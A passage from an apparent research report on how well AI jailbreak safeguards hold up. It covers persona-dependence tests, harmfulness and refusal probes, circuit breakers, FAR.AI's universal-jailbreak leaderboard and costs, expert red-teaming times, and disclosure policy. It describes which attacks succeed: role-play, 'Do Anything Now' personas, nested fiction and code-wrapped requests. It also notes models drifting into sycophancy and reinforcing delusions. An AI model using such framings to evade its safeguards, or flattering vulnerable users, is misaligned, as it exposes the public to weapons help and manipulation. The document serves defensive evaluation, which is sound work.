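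Like refusal training, rerouting is built into the model that every customer uses, so a company can't switch it off for a vetted virologist as it can a classifier. Its main practical advantage was that it adds no computation, but probes have since made it possible to run classifiers with very little.

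## Do these safeguards work equally well under every persona?

A developer might call a safeguard persona-agnostic because it isn't told which character the model is playing, because it was trained on many characters, or because tests found the same error rate for every character. Only the last means that its accuracy doesn't depend on the persona. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on text with many different system prompts, yet role-play was among the most successful strategies for getting past them in the public demonstration of February 2025.

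### Testing for persona independence

A direct test puts the same request under many personas and compares how often the safeguard catches it. Let $m(p)$ be the share of harmful exchanges that the safeguard misses under persona $p$, and $f(p)$ the share of harmless exchanges that it blocks. Full independence means that, at one fixed threshold,

$$m(p) = m(q) \quad \text{and} \quad f(p) = f(q)$$

for any two personas $p$ and $q$.

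The tester also needs a version of each request without a persona, and preferably one with a neutral introduction as long as the persona description, because prompt length alone can change a score. The harmless requests must appear under the same personas as the harmful ones. Otherwise, a filter that blocked everything under a pirate persona would get a perfect score for that persona. Someone must also check that the model's answers are harmful under each persona, since a safeguard should let useless answers through.

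The table compares two imaginary safeguards under 20 personas.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses under 19 of the personas | 1% | 6% |
| Misses under the remaining persona | 60% | 6% |
| Average misses | 4% | 6% |
| Chance of at least six harmful answers to eight questions under the worst persona | 32% | about 1 in 850,000 |

Safeguard A has the better average, but an attacker isn't limited to an average persona. Someone who tried the 20 in random order would reach the bad one after about ten tries, and could then use it for every question. (The last row assumes that the safeguard's mistakes on different questions are independent.)

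Even the worst result in a test can overstate how safe a safeguard is, because an attacker may try more personas than the tester did. If one persona in 200 defeats the safeguard, a test of 100 random personas will miss every such persona 61% of the time. An attacker who tries 1,000 will find at least one 99% of the time.

For false positives, the average across personas is more useful than the worst case, as long as it is weighted by how often people use each persona. Ordinary users don't search for the persona that gets them blocked most often. But a company whose whole product is a pirate storyteller will care only about the pirate's false-positive rate.

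Most jailbreak studies report a single success rate, measured on a model with no earlier context. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that the same attack's success rate can vary greatly with the model's earlier context. An average over a few starting contexts can therefore hide a serious weakness.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar paired test on whole models. They gave eight open models 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside eleven kinds of jailbreak. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average, and role-play was among the most effective methods. The increase was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests.

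One explanation Maple and colleagues consider for the larger models' results is that these models were refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. Such models would also refuse harmless role-play, so putting harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks would show whether this was happening.

### What a persona changes for a separate classifier

A separate classifier doesn't take on the main model's persona, but the persona still affects the text that the classifier judges. For example, an answer in the voice of a nineteenth-century physician may use words and units that are rare in the classifier's training data.

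A believable setting may weaken safeguards more than an odd voice does. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that guard models detected 91% of openly harmful requests but 24% of new prompts that placed the same kind of intent in a plausible professional context, such as a chemical safety audit. The new prompts also avoided explicit harmful terms, so the drop can't be attributed to the setting alone. A proper test of persona independence would keep the request's wording and change only the setting.

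FAR.AI ran the half of such a comparison that uses plain requests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models to label 360 forbidden requests as harmful or harmless without answering them. Half of the requests were technical questions that didn't state a harmful purpose. The models labeled 1,439 of the 1,440 cases harmful, counting refusals to give a label as "harmful", as the study did. Two of the four models still gave in to many jailbreaks, so their failures can't be explained by an inability to recognize the plain requests as harmful.

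This check used no personas, so it doesn't show whether the models would have recognized the same requests inside a role-play. FAR.AI used personas and role-play in its attacks, which combined many components at random. Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of attacks with and without each component. They withheld the components' names from the published results to avoid helping attackers, so the effect of personas isn't public.

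### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A probe reads the main model's activations, which a persona might change directly, and early research gave some reason to worry about this. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing one direction from a chat model's activations made it comply with harmful requests, while adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones. Many researchers assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness. If so, a persona that suppressed refusal would also suppress the harmfulness signal that a probe needs.

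In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the template that separates the request from the answer. At the end of the request, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the prompt, requests clustered by whether the model refused. The two directions were almost at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, according to slides by Zhao and colleagues.

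To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions had different effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as a cake recipe, the model answered "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The test separates the two effects because a greater tendency to refuse would not explain a switch to "Certainly".

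A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may mostly trigger the words models use when they refuse. The objection is a good reason to be careful with the name "refusal direction", but it doesn't undermine the finding that the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment of harm.

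Zhao's team also built a detector called Latent Guard from the harmfulness clusters. On persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. The harmfulness signal changed little after models were fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. However, the harmfulness direction varied by type of risk, so a probe trained only on weapons might miss fraud under any persona, including the default Assistant.

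Researchers know less about how a model gets from recognizing harm to refusing. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, traced part of this process in three small models by changing individual attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. In each model, one "gate" head appeared to start the process, and later heads strengthened the push toward refusal. Disabling the gate weakened 10 of the 14 later heads tested. Interfering with 26 heads in Phi-4-mini reduced refusals from 30 out of 30 to 18, but a similar experiment on Gemma-2-2B reduced them only to 29.

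Frank also found that the same keyword got different detection scores in Qwen3-8B depending on how the prompt framed it. Some of this variation is desirable, since a keyword isn't a request, but it means that even the early detection signal depends on context.

### What role-play leaves for a probe to detect

Persona prompts seem to hide harm from a probe less well than some other attacks. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured internal refusal and harmfulness signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B during successful jailbreaks. The "Do Anything Now" persona suppressed the refusal signal in the prompt but left the harmfulness signal in place. An attack that reworded the request did the reverse, and one that hid the request in computer code suppressed both signals.

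Once the model began to write the harmful answer, the harmfulness signal returned strongly for the persona and the reworded request, but only weakly for the code attack. A probe on the answer therefore provides a second opportunity to detect most of these attacks.

Results from Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that probes should be trained on activations from the words of the request rather than the end of the prompt, although the end is a convenient and common choice. When role-play defeated refusal, about three-quarters of the usual difference between harmful and harmless requests remained at the words of the request, but very little remained just before the answer. Even when the model still refused, the difference just before the answer fell to 26% to 30% of its usual strength.

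A probe that keeps three-quarters of its signal under a role can still miss many more harmful requests. Suppose its scores average 10 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. With a threshold of 5, it misses 0.6% of harmful requests. If a role lowers the harmful average to 7.5 and changes nothing else, it misses 10.6%. Lowering the threshold to 3.75 would reduce misses to 3% but raise false positives from 0.6% to 3%. Chowdhury and colleagues compared group averages, so we can't infer a real probe's error rates from their measurements.

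A study of truth offers indirect evidence that prompting a model to play a role leaves its internal judgments mostly unchanged. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and applied probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. They tested claims that are false today but that the figure would have believed. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play a role changed its answers but changed the probe's scores for these claims only a little. The role still had some effect, since the probe scored these claims as less false than other false claims on the same topics.

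Training a character into the model can have a larger effect. Scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning on a character's answers raised the scores of the false beliefs by only 0.05, while a more thorough method of character training raised them by 0.12. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly much more widely. This training raised the scores of false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28.

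If harmfulness works like truth, a probe should be more reliable under a prompted persona than a fine-tuned one. Some evidence is encouraging even for fine-tuned models. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) trained probes for harmful behavior on one misaligned model and tested them on another. The probes did better than chance for all 30 pairings, though that is a low standard for a safeguard.

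### Rerouting under nested fiction

Representation rerouting changes weights that the model uses for every persona, so a prompt can't elicit a persona that lacks the safeguard. But a persona may still shift the activations that rerouting targets.

Chua and colleagues tested circuit breakers against DeepInception, an attack that places the request inside several layers of fiction. On Llama-3.1-8B, circuit breakers reduced the attack's success rate from 24.5% to 5.2%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate barely changed, from 63.7% to 64.7%. Circuit breakers did help Qwen somewhat against a persuasion-based attack, whose success rate fell from 72.8% to 48.3%. These figures come from one training run per model, and better settings might have helped Qwen. They still show that a safeguard present in every role can work better in some roles than in others.

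The new method in the study, called HARC, links the model's recognition of harm to refusal. For a harmful prompt, part of its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_h = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ measure how closely the activations match the harmfulness and refusal directions, and $m$ is the level that both should reach. Suppose $m$ is 0.5 and a prompt gives 0.6 for harmfulness but only 0.1 for refusal. The loss is then 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal, and training pushes the refusal signal up. HARC applies a matching loss to the model's answers.

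DeepInception's success rate fell to 1.0% on both models. The code attack still worked 29% of the time on Llama and 34% on Qwen, probably because it left so little of the harmfulness signal for HARC to use. Chua and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to defeat HARC, so a version of DeepInception adapted to do so might succeed more often.

### Acting on the persona itself

Some researchers try to control the character instead. They can monitor the model for a persona vector, which is an activation pattern for a trait such as "evil", or subtract that vector from the model's activations.

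The clamping method that Lu and colleagues used works on a similar principle. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 that points toward the Assistant, and $\tau$ is the lowest permitted position along it, each activation vector $h$ changes as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0).$$

If $\tau$ is 5, the formula moves a model at position 3 up to 5 and leaves a model at position 7 where it is. Unlike a harmfulness probe, this method does not classify the request.

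A character can be dangerous without being far from the Assistant. Zhong and Li found that their vector for a compliant persona was almost at right angles to the Assistant direction, with cosine similarities of 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, so adding it moves the model slightly toward the Assistant. Clamping would therefore do little to stop a character whose main fault is doing whatever the user asks, and many jailbreaks try to create such characters.

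Suppressing a persona may also fail to restore refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested this in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model with an unusual architecture. Role-play attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time when the researchers suppressed only the persona's activation pattern, and 17.5% of the time when they also strengthened refusal.

Controlling the persona makes a model less useful to people who want role-play. The standard tests that Lu and colleagues ran on the clamped models don't measure whether the models could still write a convincing villain. Clamping is more attractive when nobody has asked for a character and the model drifts into one during an emotional conversation.

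### When context should change the verdict

A fictional or historical framing usually changes what an answer needs to contain. A novelist's poisoning scene needs a motive and a nervous host, but not a working recipe. A historian asking why the chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915 was effective needs to know about the wind and the lack of gas masks, but not how to manufacture the gas. An output classifier can allow these answers and block ones that include the dangerous details. This is consistent with persona independence because the classifier's verdict depends only on the answer's content.

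Professional and medical questions are harder because the same words can deserve different answers, so safeguards should take context into account. For example, a nurse may ask what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous, and so may someone who has just said they want to die.

One sensible rule for the most dangerous information is to let unverified context make a safeguard stricter but never more lenient. An attacker may lie to seem trustworthy, but has no reason to lie in order to seem suspicious. In terms of the earlier test, this requires only that

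$$m(p) \le m(\text{no persona})$$

for every persona $p$. The rule would be too severe for ordinary medical questions, where an occasional lie does less damage than regularly refusing nurses.

This rule limits only misses, so a developer also has to check for false positives. Villains use alarming language, which a detector can mistake for dangerous content. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and that a threshold chosen on one collection of prompts didn't carry over to another. A developer who sets a threshold on ordinary chats should therefore check it again on role-play.

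### Harms without fixed content

Flattery and manipulation don't contain specific forbidden content that a classifier can detect. "That's a brilliant idea, and you should trust yourself" is a kind response to someone redecorating a kitchen, but it could be disastrous for someone who has decided to stop taking their medication. The harm depends on what the user has said before, sometimes over weeks of conversation.

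Standard tests largely miss harms that come from repeated interaction. The safety benchmark that Maple and colleagues built on, for example, leaves out these harms and judges one answer to one prompt. In some of the conversations that Lu and colleagues studied, models reinforced delusions and encouraged people to withdraw from others. Some of these models had drifted away from the Assistant persona without any attempt at a jailbreak.

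Information about the persona can improve detection of deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, compared activations under harmful and harmless personas to find directions associated with each behavior. Across ten test collections, probes that used only these directions generalized better than probes trained on the full activations. A safeguard against sycophancy may therefore work better if it takes the persona into account, although a safeguard against weapons information should still ignore it.

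Performance under the worst persona is also a less natural measure here, because the user is usually the victim and has no reason to look for the character that will manipulate them most effectively. Average performance across the characters people actually talk to is more informative, unless a company designs a companion to keep lonely people talking and so has chosen the persona for that purpose.

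## How do deployed safeguards compare in independent tests?

Developers did most of the red-teaming described so far on their own products, each using its own questions and definition of success. To compare companies, an outsider has to run the same attacks on all their models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that also tests unreleased models for many developers, published such a comparison in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has attacked leading models for longer and with deeper access. Their results seem to conflict, since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two best-defended models it tested, while by late 2025 the institute had jailbroken every system it had tried.

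### FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks

Timm and colleagues started from 67 known jailbreaking techniques, most of which they adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request by themselves. The other 44 strengthen an attack (for example, by giving the model a persona), disguise the request, or ask for more after the first answer. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and FAR.AI tried 1,500 of them. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer built the other 500 from techniques that tend to work well.

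FAR.AI wrote or collected 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so FAR.AI tested in three rounds. In the first, it tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than half. In the second, it did the same with 24 new requests. In the last, it used all 72, and a combination that succeeded on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain. The early rounds discard few good attacks, because an attack that works 80% of the time has a 99% chance of passing the first round.

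The table counts combinations that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |
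| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |

Experience made a large difference against the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the red-teamer's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. The red-teamer hadn't tailored the combinations to any model, so someone who did would probably have found more.

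Grok 4.5 sometimes complied without a jailbreak. When FAR.AI sent it each request ten times in plain form, it answered 15 of the 180 most technical requests at least once. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

Timm and colleagues also tested older models and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. Ten of the red-teamer's combinations worked on Grok 4.3 in biology, and none of them worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

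### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This implies a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Someone planning to misuse a model would need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. Their estimate assumes an attacker who tries combinations in random order, tests each on eight requests, runs the promising ones on about a hundred more, and stops at the first success. They also adjusted for near-duplicates, because ten versions of the same trick are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated ones.

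By this method, the first jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These figures exclude biology, where the random search found no jailbreaks for any model. Both methods rank the models in the same order, but Grok's weakest domain depends on the method. Its cyberattack jailbreaks are the cheapest by average cost, at $24 each, but the most expensive by the cost of finding the first one.

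FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates the result by describing $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain. A jailbreak counted if it worked in at least one domain, and none of the jailbreaks from the random search worked reliably in biology. The figures also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which took a team of specialists to build.

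The $14,000 is a lower bound, and it comes from a simple statistical argument. If a share $q$ of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be

$$(1-q)^{1000}.$$

This falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.3%. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that at most one combination in about 330 works. An attacker drawing at random would have to test at least that many on average to find one that works, which FAR.AI estimates would cost $14,200.

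The $14,200 lower bound depends on how long FAR.AI searched. Ten times as many failed attempts would have raised it about tenfold without the models being any safer. The bound therefore doesn't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break, and FAR.AI gives the same figure for Grok and Gemini in biology. It also applies to the average cost, so even if the average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed after spending $1,420.

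More importantly, the bound applies only to someone who combines these 67 techniques at random. FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the target by changing the prompt after each failure. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but running them against every model and request would have cost far more.

### How much the automatic grader missed

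A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject, and contained at least half of the harmful details on a list prepared for that request. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the grader had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

The misses matter because a universal jailbreak has to reach 75%. If these error rates were the same for every attack, one with a true success rate $r$ would have a measured rate of

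$$0.764\,r + 0.023\,(1-r),$$

which reaches 75% only when $r$ is about 98%. In biology, the grader missed a third of the real successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would average 67% and usually fail the test. The error rates must differ between attacks, since ten combinations did pass in biology against Grok 4.3. Even so, the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, and a stricter reading of "none found in biology" would be that the grader confirmed none.

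Grading errors are less likely to explain the zeros for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The hand-checked answers included 200 from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none of them had a final label of successful jailbreak.

### How long experts need

The UK institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to defeat them. In a December 2025 talk, Davies, whose team does this work, compared two models released six months apart. The first model's safeguards took about ten minutes to defeat, because an attack that was already public worked on them. The second model's took more than seven hours.

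The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between generations of models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* more carefully describes a 40-fold difference between two particular models, and only for certain kinds of malicious request.

Davies also reported jailbreak times that varied by type of request and by company, so a single figure can mislead. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for the biological requests its developer had worked hardest to block, but about ten minutes for other harmful content. The latest models from different companies took between half an hour and five hours. Models whose weights anyone can download had improved much less, because an attacker can remove their safeguards.

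Davies attributes the progress more to companies' investment in safeguards, including separate classifiers, than to smarter models. In a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. FAR.AI's results are consistent with this view, since Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized nearly all of the plain requests as harmful but still complied with hundreds of the jailbreaks.

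The AI Security Institute has continued to find jailbreaks in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. It worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. In February, the institute also announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

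### Why one tester breaks what another can't

GPT-5.5 is the most useful case for comparing the two testers, because the institute found a universal jailbreak for it and FAR.AI found none after trying all 1,500 combinations. The definition of success can't explain the difference, since the institute's jailbreak got the model to answer every query and FAR.AI required only 75%.

Skill and persistence probably explain much of the difference. The institute's experts can study a block, guess what triggered it and change the attack. FAR.AI fixed its combinations in advance and didn't revise the ones that almost worked.

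The institute's experts may also have had better access. For earlier tests of OpenAI's biology safeguards, the company gave them prototypes, its internal policy on biological misuse, and versions of the model with some protections removed. They could also read the monitoring models' reasoning and have OpenAI switch off parts of the system to test the rest. FAR.AI used the same interface as any paying customer. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-5.5's safeguards between the two tests.

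The two ways of measuring effort can give very different costs for the same break. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time costs $1,400, a tenth of the minimum FAR.AI estimates for a random search. A model could therefore meet FAR.AI's bound and still be fairly cheap for an expert to break.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that a universal jailbreak got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two best performers in FAR.AI's tests. The paper appeared on August 3, five days after FAR.AI announced that the model had withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this criticism doesn't come from a rival.

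Real misusers probably fall between the attackers in the two tests. Unlike FAR.AI's program, they can adapt after each failure, but they can't ask OpenAI to turn off a monitor, and a company can ban them for repeated attempts. FAR.AI's results are therefore more useful for finding models that almost anyone can break, while the institute's results are more useful for estimating what a skilled and patient group could do.

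Safeguards are also harder to compare because people disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. The two sides could both be right if one counts a single forbidden answer as a jailbreak and the other counts only reliable help with dangerous work.

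### How much classifiers contributed

FAR.AI tested whole systems, so a result of zero doesn't show whether the model refused or a classifier intervened. But Timm and colleagues also recorded how often each company's system blocked a plain harmful request before the model wrote anything, as an input classifier would. The table lists these rates, averaged over the two halves of the test set, and the estimated cost of finding a first universal jailbreak by random search.

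| Domain | Grok 4.5: blocked early | Grok 4.5: first jailbreak | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked early | Gemini 3.1 Pro: first jailbreak | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked early | GPT-5.6 Sol: first jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | None found | 99% | None found | 90% | None found |
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 | 1% | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 | 11% | None found |
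| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 | 8% | None found |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 | 88% | None found |

Grok and Gemini blocked most requests early only in biology, which was also the only domain where the random search found no universal jailbreak for them. This suggests that early blocking works and that both companies could have protected the other domains better, though the grader's high miss rate in biology may explain part of the pattern.

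Early blocking only partly explains how well a model resists jailbreaks. Grok blocked 39% of the chemical requests, yet a first jailbreak cost least in chemistry. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked almost no chemical requests early and still had no universal jailbreaks in that domain, so its protection must have come from the model's own refusals or from checks on its answers.

Fable 5 blocked every plain request early, in all five domains. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes Fable's cybersecurity safeguards as a check of the model's activations followed by a classifier. Because the classifiers caught so much, FAR.AI's test provides little evidence of how Claude would behave without them. Running the same attacks on Fable and Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, would be a fair way to find out.

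SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its biology classifiers. Without them, an early version refused 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA screening, compared with 100% under the full production safeguards, so the classifiers accounted for nearly all of the difference. Sometimes the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, even though the same method could work for the dangerous sequence.

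After OpenAI repaired the model's own refusals, the classifiers had nothing left to catch on this test. How much one safeguard contributes therefore depends on how well the others work. SecureBio argues for keeping both refusals and classifiers, because an attacker may get past the classifiers and a company may switch them off for vetted customers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports how often the models themselves refused requests from the company's collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, an improvement OpenAI credits to new training techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score also suggests that its classifiers blocked many of FAR.AI's cyberattack jailbreaks, which it withstood, although OpenAI may have used harder jailbreaks than FAR.AI did.

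Anthropic's success rate of over 99% against the jailbreak that Amazon reported is for a single classifier, but it is weak evidence of how well that classifier handles unfamiliar techniques.

### How quickly the ranking goes out of date

FAR.AI ran its tests during the weeks of June 29 and July 13. In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false positives, so the version that withstood the attacks had stricter biology safeguards than the one customers used a month later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and the July results don't measure how well these models resist jailbreaks.

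A newer model can also be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer sessions. GPT-6.2 was less resistant, and Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's adjustments only a partial fix. A successful jailbreak could now do more harm than before, because OpenAI has put GPT-6.2 Astra in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity capabilities.

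Developers' own summaries are hard to compare with an outside test. In June, Anthropic concluded that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That conclusion is consistent with FAR.AI's result of zero, but it would also be consistent with an expert finding a jailbreak after a month of work.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published its results with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date defenses, so that no known or easily found jailbreak built from the 67 techniques reliably elicits practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. It currently covers only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues recommend defenses including classifiers on prompts and answers, probes on activations, and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

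Failing this standard means that a model can be broken with public techniques that other companies already block. Passing is much less informative, because a technique outside the list or an attacker who adapts may still break the model, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The standard is also an alternative to judging a leak by what rival models already provide. Under it, every company would have to match defenses that more careful companies already use, so the requirement is at least achievable. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it of the models they buy.

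The main weakness of the test behind the standard is that all 360 requests are harmful, so a model's score doesn't fall if it also refuses harmless ones. The leaderboard doesn't show, for example, how often Fable 5's broad biology block stopped harmless requests. A better test would include harmless requests on the same subjects and publish the false-positive rate alongside the number of jailbreaks.

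### Where to report a jailbreak

An outsider who finds a universal jailbreak may have no safe way to tell the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a real way to report one. For weapons-related jailbreaks, they write, both companies require the researcher to be accepted into a bounty program and sign a nondisclosure agreement. These agreements have no end date, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It's unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same flaw.

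Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. As a result, Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply when he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and attached redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon.

Companies have a good reason to want secrecy, because a working jailbreak posted on social media before the developer fixes it could help someone build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. They propose keeping the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but letting researchers describe their findings in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set waiting period has passed. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected companies immediately.

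Google objects instead that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, which a reporting program wouldn't speed up. It directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found they could complain about one answer but not describe a jailbreak method. They also dispute that fixes are slow. Anthropic's experience in June supports them, since within three weeks it had trained a classifier against the technique Amazon reported. Google's argument is stronger for a model with hundreds of weaknesses, because fixing one reported jailbreak would leave the rest.

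Another dispute is over who decides how serious a jailbreak is. Developers grade the reports themselves, often with rubrics that researchers can't see, and admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. Anthropic has moved furthest from this in cybersecurity. Anyone can now report a cyber jailbreak for Fable 5 without signing an agreement, and can publish it after agreeing on the timing with the company, though Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Anthropic is also drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like the same openness for weapons-related jailbreaks, and suspect that cybersecurity came first because of pressure from the US government.

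In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by one standard, notify every affected company and set a deadline for publication. A center at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute has done this for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same center. The tool still depends on companies choosing to respond. A clearinghouse would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which it would need to protect from people who want to use them.

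## Which attacks and harms still get through?

A safeguard that fails to stop an attack can still help if getting past it makes the answer worse. For example, if an attacker has to ask a question in cipher and get the answer in cipher, the extra work may cause the model to make mistakes that a non-expert wouldn't notice until an experiment failed. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax.

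### How much accuracy a jailbreak costs

Cunningham and colleagues found early evidence that attacks that get past classifiers can also make a model less accurate. They tested two attacks of the kind that had beaten Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers. Claude Opus 4's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

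The absolute loss is the difference between the two scores, while the relative loss is that difference as a share of the original score. For the more damaging attack,

$$\text{absolute loss} = 74.2 - 32.3 = 41.9 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{relative loss} = \frac{41.9}{74.2} \approx 56\%.$$

The 56% figure understates the damage because each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the attack left the model only slightly above that. But the large difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggested that attackers could find others that reduce the model's performance less.

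Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from Anthropic's bug bounty and expert red-teamers, on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a patient attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 20.4 points on average, a relative loss of 33.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.1 points, or 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, it scored higher on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

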